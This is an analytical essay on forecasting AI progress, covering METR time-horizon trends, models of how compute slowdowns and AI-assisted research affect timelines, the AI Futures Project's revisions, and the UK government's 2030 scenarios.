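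A different set of tasks can change the trend much more. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems whose lengths human annotators had estimated. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the time horizon grew 6-fold on METR's tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. This is probably because the annotators underestimated how long the easy problems take. Four problems that they expected to take less than 15 minutes took METR's contractors about 33 minutes on average. Such errors shorten the time horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones, which makes growth look faster.

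Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes from the wide interval for Opus 4.6 that nobody can tell whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real. That is fair for a few months of data. But since 2024, both sets of METR tasks show faster growth than the seven-month trend, so some acceleration is likely, though the estimated doubling time of 88.6 days is too precise.

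A real acceleration could still be temporary. Kwa and colleagues suggested that developers may have sped up progress in 2024 and 2025 by training models to carry out long sequences of actions. If the easiest gains from that training run out, growth will slow again. They thought such training was more likely to raise the growth rate, and expected AI systems to speed up AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours.

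METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic supports that second expectation. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal research. Its main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the models' scores on an index combining benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders can't check it.

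thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that, judging by public models alone, progress could have jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. The newer unreleased models don't fit that explanation, which strengthens the case for a sustained change.

This acceleration began too late to explain the 88.6-day doubling time, which comes from models released up to November 2025, so it would come on top of the earlier one. If the growth of time horizons sped up as much as the index did, they would double about every 47 days, and the 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6 would have been complete by August 2026. METR's tasks are too short to show whether this happened.

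Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in everyday work than METR's chart suggests. He finds that the time horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His evidence covers a short period and includes little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

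Kwa and colleagues had tested whether progress is slower on messy tasks. They scored their tasks on 16 features of real work, such as unclear goals and changing conditions. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but among tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. None of their tasks scored above 8 out of 16, and they rated writing a good research paper at 9 to 15. The test therefore provides little evidence about the kind of work in Naam's data.

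## What slower compute growth would do to AI capability

METR's extrapolation has no separate input for compute, so it can't be used to forecast the effect of slower compute growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model that can. In its first scenario, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029. In the second, compute follows OpenAI's own spending projection from 2025, and growth slows from about 2028, which is plausible because large clusters take a long time to build. AI then reaches the one-month horizon in 2033.

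### From compute to time horizon

The model concerns R&D compute, which a developer uses to train models and run experiments but not to serve customers. Training compute is C, experimental compute is E, and A is accumulated algorithmic progress. The first assumption is that effective compute, A × C, alone determines the time horizon:

time horizon = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. The second assumption is that algorithms improve through experiments:

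yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and b measures how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^b. This rate is steady only if E^λ and A^b grow equally fast, so in the long run

growth in A = (λ/b) × growth in E

Growth in these formulas means the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute, C and E grow equally fast, and so

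growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/b) × growth in R&D compute

where γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon when effective compute rises by 1%.

Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because time horizons and R&D compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which is possible under the formula only if γ didn't change. A constant γ means that F is a power law. If that holds after 2025, the growth rate of time horizons will be proportional to the growth rate of compute.

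Halving compute growth therefore lengthens a seven-month doubling time to 14 months. Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving it means going from 4x a year to 2x, or from 9x to 3x.

OpenAI's R&D compute and the time horizons of its models grew at nearly the same rate, roughly 3.3x a year. This agrees fairly well with the paper's separate parameter estimates (γ = 0.454 and λ/b = 0.95), which imply that time horizons should grow 0.89 times as fast as compute.

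The historical record contains no slowdown in compute growth, so it can't show how time horizons would respond to one. Anything else that grew steadily over those years, such as research staff, would also correlate with time horizons. The compute estimates are also rough. Whitfill and colleagues built them from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars to FLOP by guessing which chips OpenAI used, how heavily it used them and what it paid.

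### Why harder milestones slip further

The slower scenario uses a projection to 2030 that The Information published in September 2025. It assumes that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative and offer a web tool for trying other compute paths.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
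| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

AI capability doubles at its original rate until compute growth slows, and more slowly after that. A harder milestone requires more doublings after the slowdown begins, so it is delayed longer.

The table also shows roughly how slow progress is in that period. At the old rate, going from one working week to one working month takes about 14 months. The slowdown adds two years to this step, so progress takes about 2.7 times as long. The 80% time horizon is about a tenth of the 50% one, so it reaches a given length nearly two years later at the old rate and about five years later at the slower one. Adding those three extra years to the four-year delay gives the seven years in the last row. The factor of 2.7 is approximate because the published delays are in whole years.

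The two scenarios differ only in OpenAI's spending, so that spending accounts for the whole gap between them. In 2033, when the slower path reaches one month, the old trend reaches nearly ten working years, more than 100 times as long.

Dates after 2030 depend heavily on a single year of OpenAI's projection. If progress takes 2.7 times as long as before, compute grows about 1.56x a year in the long run. If computing power per dollar improves 1.35x a year, as Epoch AI estimates, spending grows only 1.16x a year. If OpenAI had projected spending growth of 1.4x for 2029–2030, progress would take only 1.9 times as long, and the later milestones would slip about half as much.

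### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models that use the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which together span about four orders of magnitude of training compute. They fitted one slope to 30 data points from several benchmarks, with a separate intercept for each combination of model family and benchmark. The fit had an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

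The lines flatten slightly at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with less data per parameter than an efficient design would use. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same prediction error, which raised R² to 0.949.

The researchers calculated most of the time horizons in this test from benchmark scores. The exception is Llama, which they measured on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains that an overall score isn't enough to determine both the time horizon and the steepness of the success curve, so the method fixes the steepness at its average on METR's own tasks. This can cause large errors for models whose time horizon is far from the benchmark's median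 task length. The weakest and strongest models are most prone to this error, and they also most affect the slope and whether the line bends.

When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as compute grows, R² rose to 0.972 and the forecast delay to the one-week milestone grew from two years to seven. With diminishing returns, each doubling of the time horizon takes more compute than the last, so more of the compute growth needed to reach the milestone falls in the period of slower growth. They treat their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

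The test supports a stable relationship between training compute and time horizon when algorithms stay the same, but it can't show whether algorithms improve in proportion to experimental compute, which the argument also assumes.

### What the model holds fixed

Both scenarios assume that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate of 1.35x a year. This assumption matters most after 2030, when spending grows slowly and cheaper computing accounts for about two thirds of the growth in compute. If computing power per dollar improved only 1.2x a year, total compute would grow 1.39x a year instead of 1.56x, and each further doubling of the time horizon would take about a third longer.

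The model also assumes that training and experiments use constant shares of R&D compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues show that this assumption causes no error if the two kinds of compute grow equally fast, or if the ratio of experimental to training compute equals λ/b. They find both conditions plausible. But they put training at a tenth of R&D compute, which makes the ratio 9, and they estimate λ/b at 0.95, so only equal growth can justify the assumption.

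The training share can change quickly, as it did with GPT-5. If it fell from 10% to 5% over three years, time horizons would grow about 9% more slowly at the old rate of compute growth, and about a quarter more slowly after the slowdown. A developer could also soften a slowdown by raising the training share. By the paper's estimates, raising it from 10% to 30% would lengthen the time horizon by a factor of about 1.5, a one-time gain equal to roughly ten months of progress at the slower rate.

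The assumption that research depends only on experiments seems harder to defend, since the paper cites an estimate that researchers' labour has about twice the weight of experimental compute in algorithmic progress at OpenAI. Adding labour to the model changes the result little, though. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, because compute still contributes directly through training and staff grow too slowly to make up for the lost compute. If investors cut hiring and compute together, the reduction is again 50%.

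AI systems that do research could change this answer because their number can grow much faster than the number of human researchers. If they made the effective research workforce grow tenfold each year, the effect of halved compute growth would fall to about a quarter under the same equation. Whitfill and colleagues exclude the stronger possibility of a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms at an accelerating rate without more compute, so their forecast applies only until such an acceleration begins.

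Compute might limit AI researchers too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training compute is large enough to use them. If algorithms are plentiful in this case, effective compute is the square of training compute, so it stops growing if training compute does. In the long run, effective compute would grow twice as fast as training compute, close to the 1.95 times in the Whitfill model. Halving compute growth would still halve progress, however many AI researchers a company had.

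The formula overstates delays by leaving out an adjustment period, during which algorithms would keep improving at close to their old rate after compute growth fell. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this period because its half-life is only months when compute grows quickly. But the half-life lengthens in proportion as compute growth falls. If the half-life is now three to six months, including the adjustment would shorten the long-run delays by about five to ten months.

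### OpenAI's plans after the forecast

OpenAI has repeatedly raised its compute spending plans since the paper came out. It gave investors a figure of roughly $600 billion through 2030 in February 2026, and a July presentation put the total at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Also in July, Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reported that new agreements with cloud providers had raised planned cloud spending to $750 billion. Stan warns that the $856 billion covers "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from a wider definition.

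A larger total may not remove the slowdown, because time-horizon growth in the model depends on how fast compute grows each year. The table assumes that every total covers 2026 to 2030, that spending starts from the $50 billion OpenAI planned for 2026 and grows at a constant rate, and that computing power per dollar improves 1.35x a year. It applies the model to total compute because the reported totals don't separate out R&D.

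| Total spending, 2026–2030 | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Implied doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 1.45x | 2.0x | 12.4 months |
| $750 billion | 1.57x | 2.1x | 11.1 months |
| $856 billion | 1.65x | 2.2x | 10.4 months |

Raising the plan by 43% shortens the doubling time by only two months. Keeping compute growth at 3.3x a year would take about $2.9 trillion over the five years.

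Reports that separate out R&D compute still point to a slowdown around 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* puts training costs in the early-2026 plan at $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. Digital Today, also citing documents that OpenAI gave investors early in the year, reports $121 billion for research compute in 2028. If both reports use the same category, about $222 billion remains for 2029 and 2030, an average of $111 billion a year. Spending would then double in 2027, nearly double again in 2028 and stop growing. After that, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, and time horizons would double about every 28 months, even more slowly than in the original scenario, where they double about every 19 months.

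The higher July total may have changed that path, but nobody has published its yearly breakdown. The path also depends on revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. Signed contracts cover less. Yang (2026) reported in the Chinese outlet DoNews that a Bernstein analyst's tally of OpenAI's disclosed agreements came to $614 billion by 2030, assuming every project finishes on schedule.

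Newer figures also suggest that OpenAI has brought some spending forward. In December, Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reported a projected cash burn of $40 billion for 2027, with revenue tripling to $105 billion. Revenue plus cash burn, a rough measure of total spending, comes to about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027, compared with $55 billion and $119 billion in the early-2026 plan. Projected spending is now higher in both years, but its growth from 2026 to 2027 has fallen from 2.2x to 1.8x.

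### Did compute growth rise with time horizons?

Time horizons grew faster after 2024, which allows a direct test of the theory. OpenAI's compute and time horizons had been growing at about the same rate, so under the theory, compute growth should have risen as much as time-horizon growth did. The last column below instead shows how fast algorithms must have improved, according to the paper's formula, if training compute kept growing 5x a year and γ stayed at 0.454.

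| Models in METR's trend | Growth in time horizon per year | Compute growth the theory requires | Algorithmic progress needed if compute grows 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 3.6x | 3.6x | 3.4x |
| Since 2023 | 6.9x | 6.9x | 14x |
| Since 2024 | 17x | 17x | about 110x |

Compute growth did not rise that much. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* puts the company's computing capacity at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, or growth of roughly 3.1x a year. Adjusting for improvements in chip efficiency at EPRI's rates raises this to 4.1x to 4.7x a year. That would shorten the doubling time from seven months to 5.4 to 5.9 months, still longer than any of METR's estimates since 2023.

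Those figures include compute for serving customers, so R&D compute probably grew more slowly. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's R&D spending, including staff, rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. With computing power per dollar improving 1.35x, a 2.5-fold rise in spending buys about 3.3 times as much compute, which matches the old rate. Epoch AI (2026) still puts industry-wide growth in frontier training compute at 5x a year.

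The theory fails this test unless METR's recent trend is badly wrong. METR's fastest rate is probably too high, but even the 109-day doubling time from its older tasks means growth of about 10x a year, more than twice the highest estimate of OpenAI's compute growth. A delayed effect of the 2023 surge in chip sales might explain some of the speedup in 2024, but that effect would have faded before Claude Opus 4.6 doubled the record in early 2026.

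Better algorithms could explain more of the trend since 2023. Matching that trend would take algorithmic progress of 14x a year, which is close to the 16x median estimate of catch-up progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5x a year, but their 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x also includes 14x. Matching the trend since 2024 would take 110x a year, far outside that interval, so γ has probably changed as well. The estimate of γ comes from models that developers hadn't trained to carry out long sequences of actions. Such training may lengthen time horizons more for the same effective compute.

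Kwa and colleagues expected developers to respond to limits on compute by investing more in algorithms, which would offset part of the slowdown. This cannot happen in the Whitfill model, where algorithms improve only through experiments that also need compute. METR's findings at Anthropic fit Kwa and colleagues' view better, since METR attributed most of the acceleration there to the company's own AI rather than to faster growth in training compute.

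Slower compute growth would still matter if algorithms improved independently of compute. With training compute growing 5x a year and algorithms improving 14x, compute accounts for about 38% of the growth in effective compute. Halving compute growth would then slow the growth of time horizons by 19%, compared with 50% in the paper.

### The delay from a 2026 starting point

The acceleration also changes how many doublings remain when compute slows. Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, which would have to double a little over seven times to reach one month. The table starts from that horizon and assumes that progress takes 2.7 times as long from January 2028, as in the original scenario.

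| Doubling time until 2028 | One-month tasks at 80%, no slowdown | With the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | December 2029 | Early 2033 | 3.3 years |
| 130.8 days | August 2028 | October 2029 | 1.1 years |
| 88.6 days | November 2027 | November 2027 | None |

The published delay for this milestone was seven years. The stronger starting point cuts that delay by more than half even at the slowest of the three rates, and at the fastest rate AI reaches the milestone before the slowdown begins. Milestones for longer tasks would still be delayed. At the slowest rate, reaching a one-year time horizon at 80% reliability requires another 3.6 doublings, which would take about two years on the old trend but more than five after the slowdown.

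## The AI Futures Project's model of when AI automates coding

Whitfill and colleagues left out the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project, which also published the AI 2027 compute forecast, built its next model around that possibility. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the December 2025 version. It estimates when a company will have an Automated Coder, an AI able to replace all the coders at a leading AI company, and how long AI will then take to become superintelligent. Its estimate for full coding automation is three to five years later than that of the group's earlier model, published with AI 2027.

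### How the model works

The model's name for accumulated algorithmic progress is software efficiency, S. Software improves through research:

yearly gain in S ∝ S^(1−β) × research effort

The exponent β measures how much harder improvements get to find, as b does in the Whitfill model. Research effort in the Whitfill model comes only from experimental compute, but in this model it also depends on coding labour and research taste (the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them), and AI contributes to both. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, along an S-shaped curve that ends at the Automated Coder. The extra coding speeds up research, which raises effective compute further.

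Several assumptions keep this loop weak at first. Coding tasks that AI can't yet automate delay the rest. Extra coders in parallel bring diminishing returns, so 100 times the coding labour counts as only about 10 times as much. Experiments also need compute, however quickly AI writes the code for them. With forecaster Eli Lifland's median settings, AI was speeding up software research by only 1.1x in late 2025.

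The model uses METR's time horizons in only one step. The forecaster decides what 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would have, extends METR's trend to that length, and finds the corresponding effective compute. Daniel Kokotajlo chose a horizon of three years of work, and Lifland chose roughly 125 years. A developer of the model notes that Cotra's biological anchors could also be used to estimate this effective compute.

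The model has 33 parameters. Each simulation draws values for parameters such as the present doubling time, the required time horizon and β from distributions that the forecaster has chosen. Data supports only some of these distributions, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The shares of compute that go to training, experiments and running AI coders stay constant, although a company with plenty of AI coders would probably want to change them. On the project's website, readers can move sliders for the five most influential parameters and switch off parts of the model.

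The forecasters then adjust the model's result using their own judgement. In December 2025, Kokotajlo added a year to the model's dates, and Lifland added about a year and a half, mainly to account for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data.

### How one parameter moves the date by years

Another of the parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Call it d. At d = 1 every doubling is equally hard, and at d = 0.9 each takes 10% less than the last. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

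T × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

The table applies this formula to calendar time. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026 and uses a first doubling time of 5.5 months, the forecasters' median in December 2025.

| d | Three years of work | 125 years of work | Infinite time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2033 | 2038 | Never |
| 1 | Late 2031 | Early 2034 | Never |
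| 0.95 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2031 | 2035 |
| 0.9 | Mid-2029 | End of 2029 | 2030 |

Lowering d from 1 to 0.9 brings the three-year milestone forward by more than two years and the 125-year milestone by more than four. It also makes the choice of milestone much less important, because the gap between the two shrinks from two and a half years to about six months.

The full model is even more sensitive, because it applies d to effective compute and expects compute growth to slow. If d is close to 1, the last doublings fall in the period of slow growth. When a developer set d to 0.99 and left the other settings alone, the model forecast the Automated Coder for January 2040. With Kokotajlo's settings, constant doublings moved the date from 2029 to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this one parameter could move the date from 2028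 to 2049. The paper doesn't endorse that much sensitivity, and presents an alternative model with only eight parameters.

### titotal's critique and the reply

The AI 2027 timelines model used the same kind of curve but allowed for less uncertainty. It gave roughly equal weight to the time horizon doubling at a constant rate and to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. It fixed the starting time horizon at 15 minutes and the reduction at 10%. In June 2025, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model's code and written justification.

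With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the accelerating curve reaches infinity after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, before the end of 2029. After that, the formula gives complex numbers. The 45 months doesn't depend on the starting time horizon or on the ability an AI needs to automate coding. titotal pointed out that a model that started with a time horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years would still reach it by 2029.

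titotal also attacked the reasons for expecting this acceleration. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it really is, so it is a reason to expect slower growth. The forecasters dropped the argument. They also conceded that a graph they had shared online didn't show a typical run of the model, accepted part of a criticism of their benchmark forecasts, and paid titotal $500 for finding the problems. Lifland's revised version put uncertainty on the 10%.

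They still kept the accelerating curve, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If such an AI will ever exist, the trend must reach infinity at some date. This is a fair argument that constant doublings can't continue all the way to that point, but it doesn't establish the date, which comes entirely from T and d. Kokotajlo accepts that a sudden jump could also produce an infinite time horizon.

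A reader of the December 2025 post raised a problem that may be more serious. If time horizon rises more steeply with effective compute, the scale on which METR measures ability changes, but the effective compute needed to automate a company's coding doesn't necessarily fall. In the model it does fall, because the forecaster sets the requirement for automation as a time horizon.

The December 2025 version fixed other errors. It also moved the median-settings date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone, from January 2027 on the old model's accelerating curve to December 2031. About two of the five added years come from a smaller AI speedup of research before coding is fully automated. The old model had assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast, without improvements getting harder to find. A bug had also overstated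 AI's contribution in the intermediate years. Slower projected growth in compute and staff, accounting for the compute that experiments need, and new parameter estimates added about a year each. Most of the delay therefore came from correcting the model rather than from new evidence about AI.

### The April 2026 update

Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group had adopted METR's Time Horizon 1.1 and shortened its doubling times from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement from three years of work to one.

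The group doesn't separate these effects, but the formula above gives a rough idea of their size. The table again starts from 70 minutes in February 2026, with d = 0.9.

| First doubling | Three years of work | One year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | June 2029 | March 2029 |
| 4 months | July 2028 | May 2028 |

The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 10 or 11 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by 2 or 3. The lower requirement accounts for more of the change when d = 1, but the shorter doubling time still accounts for about 70% of it on a logarithmic scale. Dividing the requirement by three removes only 1.6 of about 12 doublings, whereas a shorter doubling time speeds up all of them.

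Together, the two changes account for about 13 of the roughly 18 months that Kokotajlo's median moved. Opus 4.6's unexpectedly long time horizon may account for some of the rest, since the table uses the same starting point throughout.

### From time horizons to coding uplift

By August 2026 the forecasters had found a way to rely less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1x means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

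months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x. These values imply 4.2 doublings over 21 months, which gives May 2028. Because there are so few doublings, the shape of the curve has little effect on the date. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the date would be three months earlier, compared with 28 months earlier for the three-year milestone in the first table.

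Current uplift is hard to measure, though. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x. In Kokotajlo's calculation, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2030 if current uplift is 1.04x and in September 2027 if it is 4x. These dates are less than three years apart, even though the gain above 1x is 75 times larger in the second case.

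Lifland and colleagues also tried extrapolating revenue, and found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people choose the parameters for each method and the methods share the rest of the model. Their final forecasts, which assume that companies develop AI as fast as they can, still differed widely.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
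|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Until 2026, there was little sign that AI was greatly speeding up its own development. Capabilities began improving faster in 2024, before AI could have helped researchers much. Kokotajlo thought the most likely cause was a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts. He expected growth to slow again once this training took up most of the available compute. When the group graded AI 2027 in February 2026, it found that AI's boost to research was only about 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

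METR's November report on Anthropic is the best evidence on the other side. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated progress at roughly double the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR warned that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the acceleration look larger.

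The Indian Express reported that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double their rating a few months earlier. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if the polls were right, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity has produced only about a twofold gain in the company's progress. One would expect such a gap under the AI Futures Model, since experiments still need compute.

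Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much", and argued that explaining the speedup would help others go faster.

The forecasters changed their dates within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimates to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. That is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is about 1.7). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

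All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When the group kept only the simulations in which AI's boost had reached 1.7x by November 2026, the median date was February 2027.

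That last date deserves the least trust. Selecting the few simulations that match a surprising observation makes sense if the model is right and some parameters were wrong, but the surprise could equally mean that the model itself is wrong. In that case, the selected simulations are a poor guide to later events. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with moving the dates forward but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

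### Can the feedback sustain itself?

A boost of 1.7x doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a parameter, r, for the returns to software research. Once AI does the research, progress accelerates without extra compute only if r is greater than 1. r falls if improvements quickly get harder to find, or if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

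The December 2025 model has a similar condition for research taste. With Lifland's median settings, improvements in taste alone aren't enough to meet it, and each doubling of AI's boost to research takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings get faster. In the rest, growing compute and better coding can still speed up progress.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a reason to expect weaker feedback. If the most important algorithmic improvements show their value only in large training runs, AI researchers can't find them with small experiments. METR saw no major bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding because its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

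### Progress with a tenth of the compute

The strength of the feedback also determines how much a cut in compute would slow AI progress. In 2026, a developer of the AI Futures Model simulated a company that loses 90% of its R&D compute, with equal cuts to experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. In the median case, it progressed about 6 times more slowly than a company that kept all its compute, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Compute and staff stopped growing at both companies, so the slowdown would be larger relative to a rival that was still expanding.

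The developer had to change the model first. The original multiplies all past training compute by today's software efficiency, as if each new algorithm also improved training already done. Under the original, a company that lost most of its compute would keep nearly all the benefit of new algorithms, and progress would slow by about half or less. In the changed version, a better algorithm helps only with training done after its discovery.

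Progress is ten times slower at first, because the company can do only a tenth as much training. Software keeps improving, however, and each operation becomes more valuable, so progress partly recovers. Solving the changed model's equations for the later period gives

slowdown = (k × 10^β)^(1 / (1 + β))

where k is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort. Suppose k is 4. The slowdown is 4.8 if β is 0.25, 6.3 if β is 1, and about 8 if β is 3.

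With less compute, the company needs better software to reach the same capability. The slowdown stays close to k if β is low, because that software isn't much harder to find, and approaches the full factor of 10 if β is high, because each improvement makes the next one considerably harder. In the Whitfill model, by contrast, a one-time cut in compute would delay progress but not permanently slow it, as long as compute kept growing at its old rate.

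The value of k depends on how well AI researchers can make up for missing experiments. The model treats experimental compute as the main bottleneck once AI does most of the research, so k is large and even abundant AI labour does little to offset the cut. In a simulated cut two years before the Automated Coder, the median slowdown was about 5. If AI researchers learned to get more from each experiment, or moved to research that needs fewer experiments, k and the slowdown would both fall. The developers estimated how strongly research responds to experimental compute by polling AI researchers, whose experience is with human teams.

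## Slow, continued and rapid progress: scenarios written for governments and expert surveys

The AI Futures Project predicts dates for milestones and revises them within days of new evidence. Two recent sets of scenarios for officials planning several years ahead instead describe what AI might be able to do in 2030, without giving a probability for each outcome.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, sorts five scenarios into three trajectories. By 2030, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks if progress slows, matches most humans at most cognitive tasks if progress continues, and outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks if progress takes off.

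### How the British scenarios work

The scenarios combine six "critical uncertainties", factors that are very important and hard to foresee. Each has a scale from 1 to 5 whose ends are plausible extremes for 2030. A 5 means more of what is named in the column heading, so it is desirable for security and undesirable for labour displacement.

| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Model access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
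|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Capability is the same within each trajectory, so a reader can compare two societies with equally capable AI. Labour displacement rises from 1 to 3 between the two slow scenarios and from 2 to 4 between the two continued ones, but by only one point from a slow scenario to its continued counterpart. The scores are judgements, so they reflect an assumption that how society uses AI affects jobs more than the difference between slow and continued progress does.

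The match isn't perfect, because AI can automate most remote work "by 2030" in Augmented Growth but "from 2029 onwards" in Transformation Economy. Having less time to adjust could explain some of the extra disruption in Transformation Economy. The third trajectory has only one scenario, which combines very capable AI with the lowest scores for security and cooperation, so a planner can't use it to work out how dangerous the same AI would be in a more cooperative world.

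All five scenarios leave out new interventions by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. They also generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, although the report acknowledges that law, culture or limited access could prevent this.

The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside its scope, and its selection method doesn't indicate likelihood either. The fact that two of the five scenarios involve slow progress therefore doesn't make slow progress 40% likely. For the original set, developed in 2023, the team combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures, cut them to 13 by removing incoherent ones, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. The team added Augmented Growth in 2026, partly to balance risks with opportunities.

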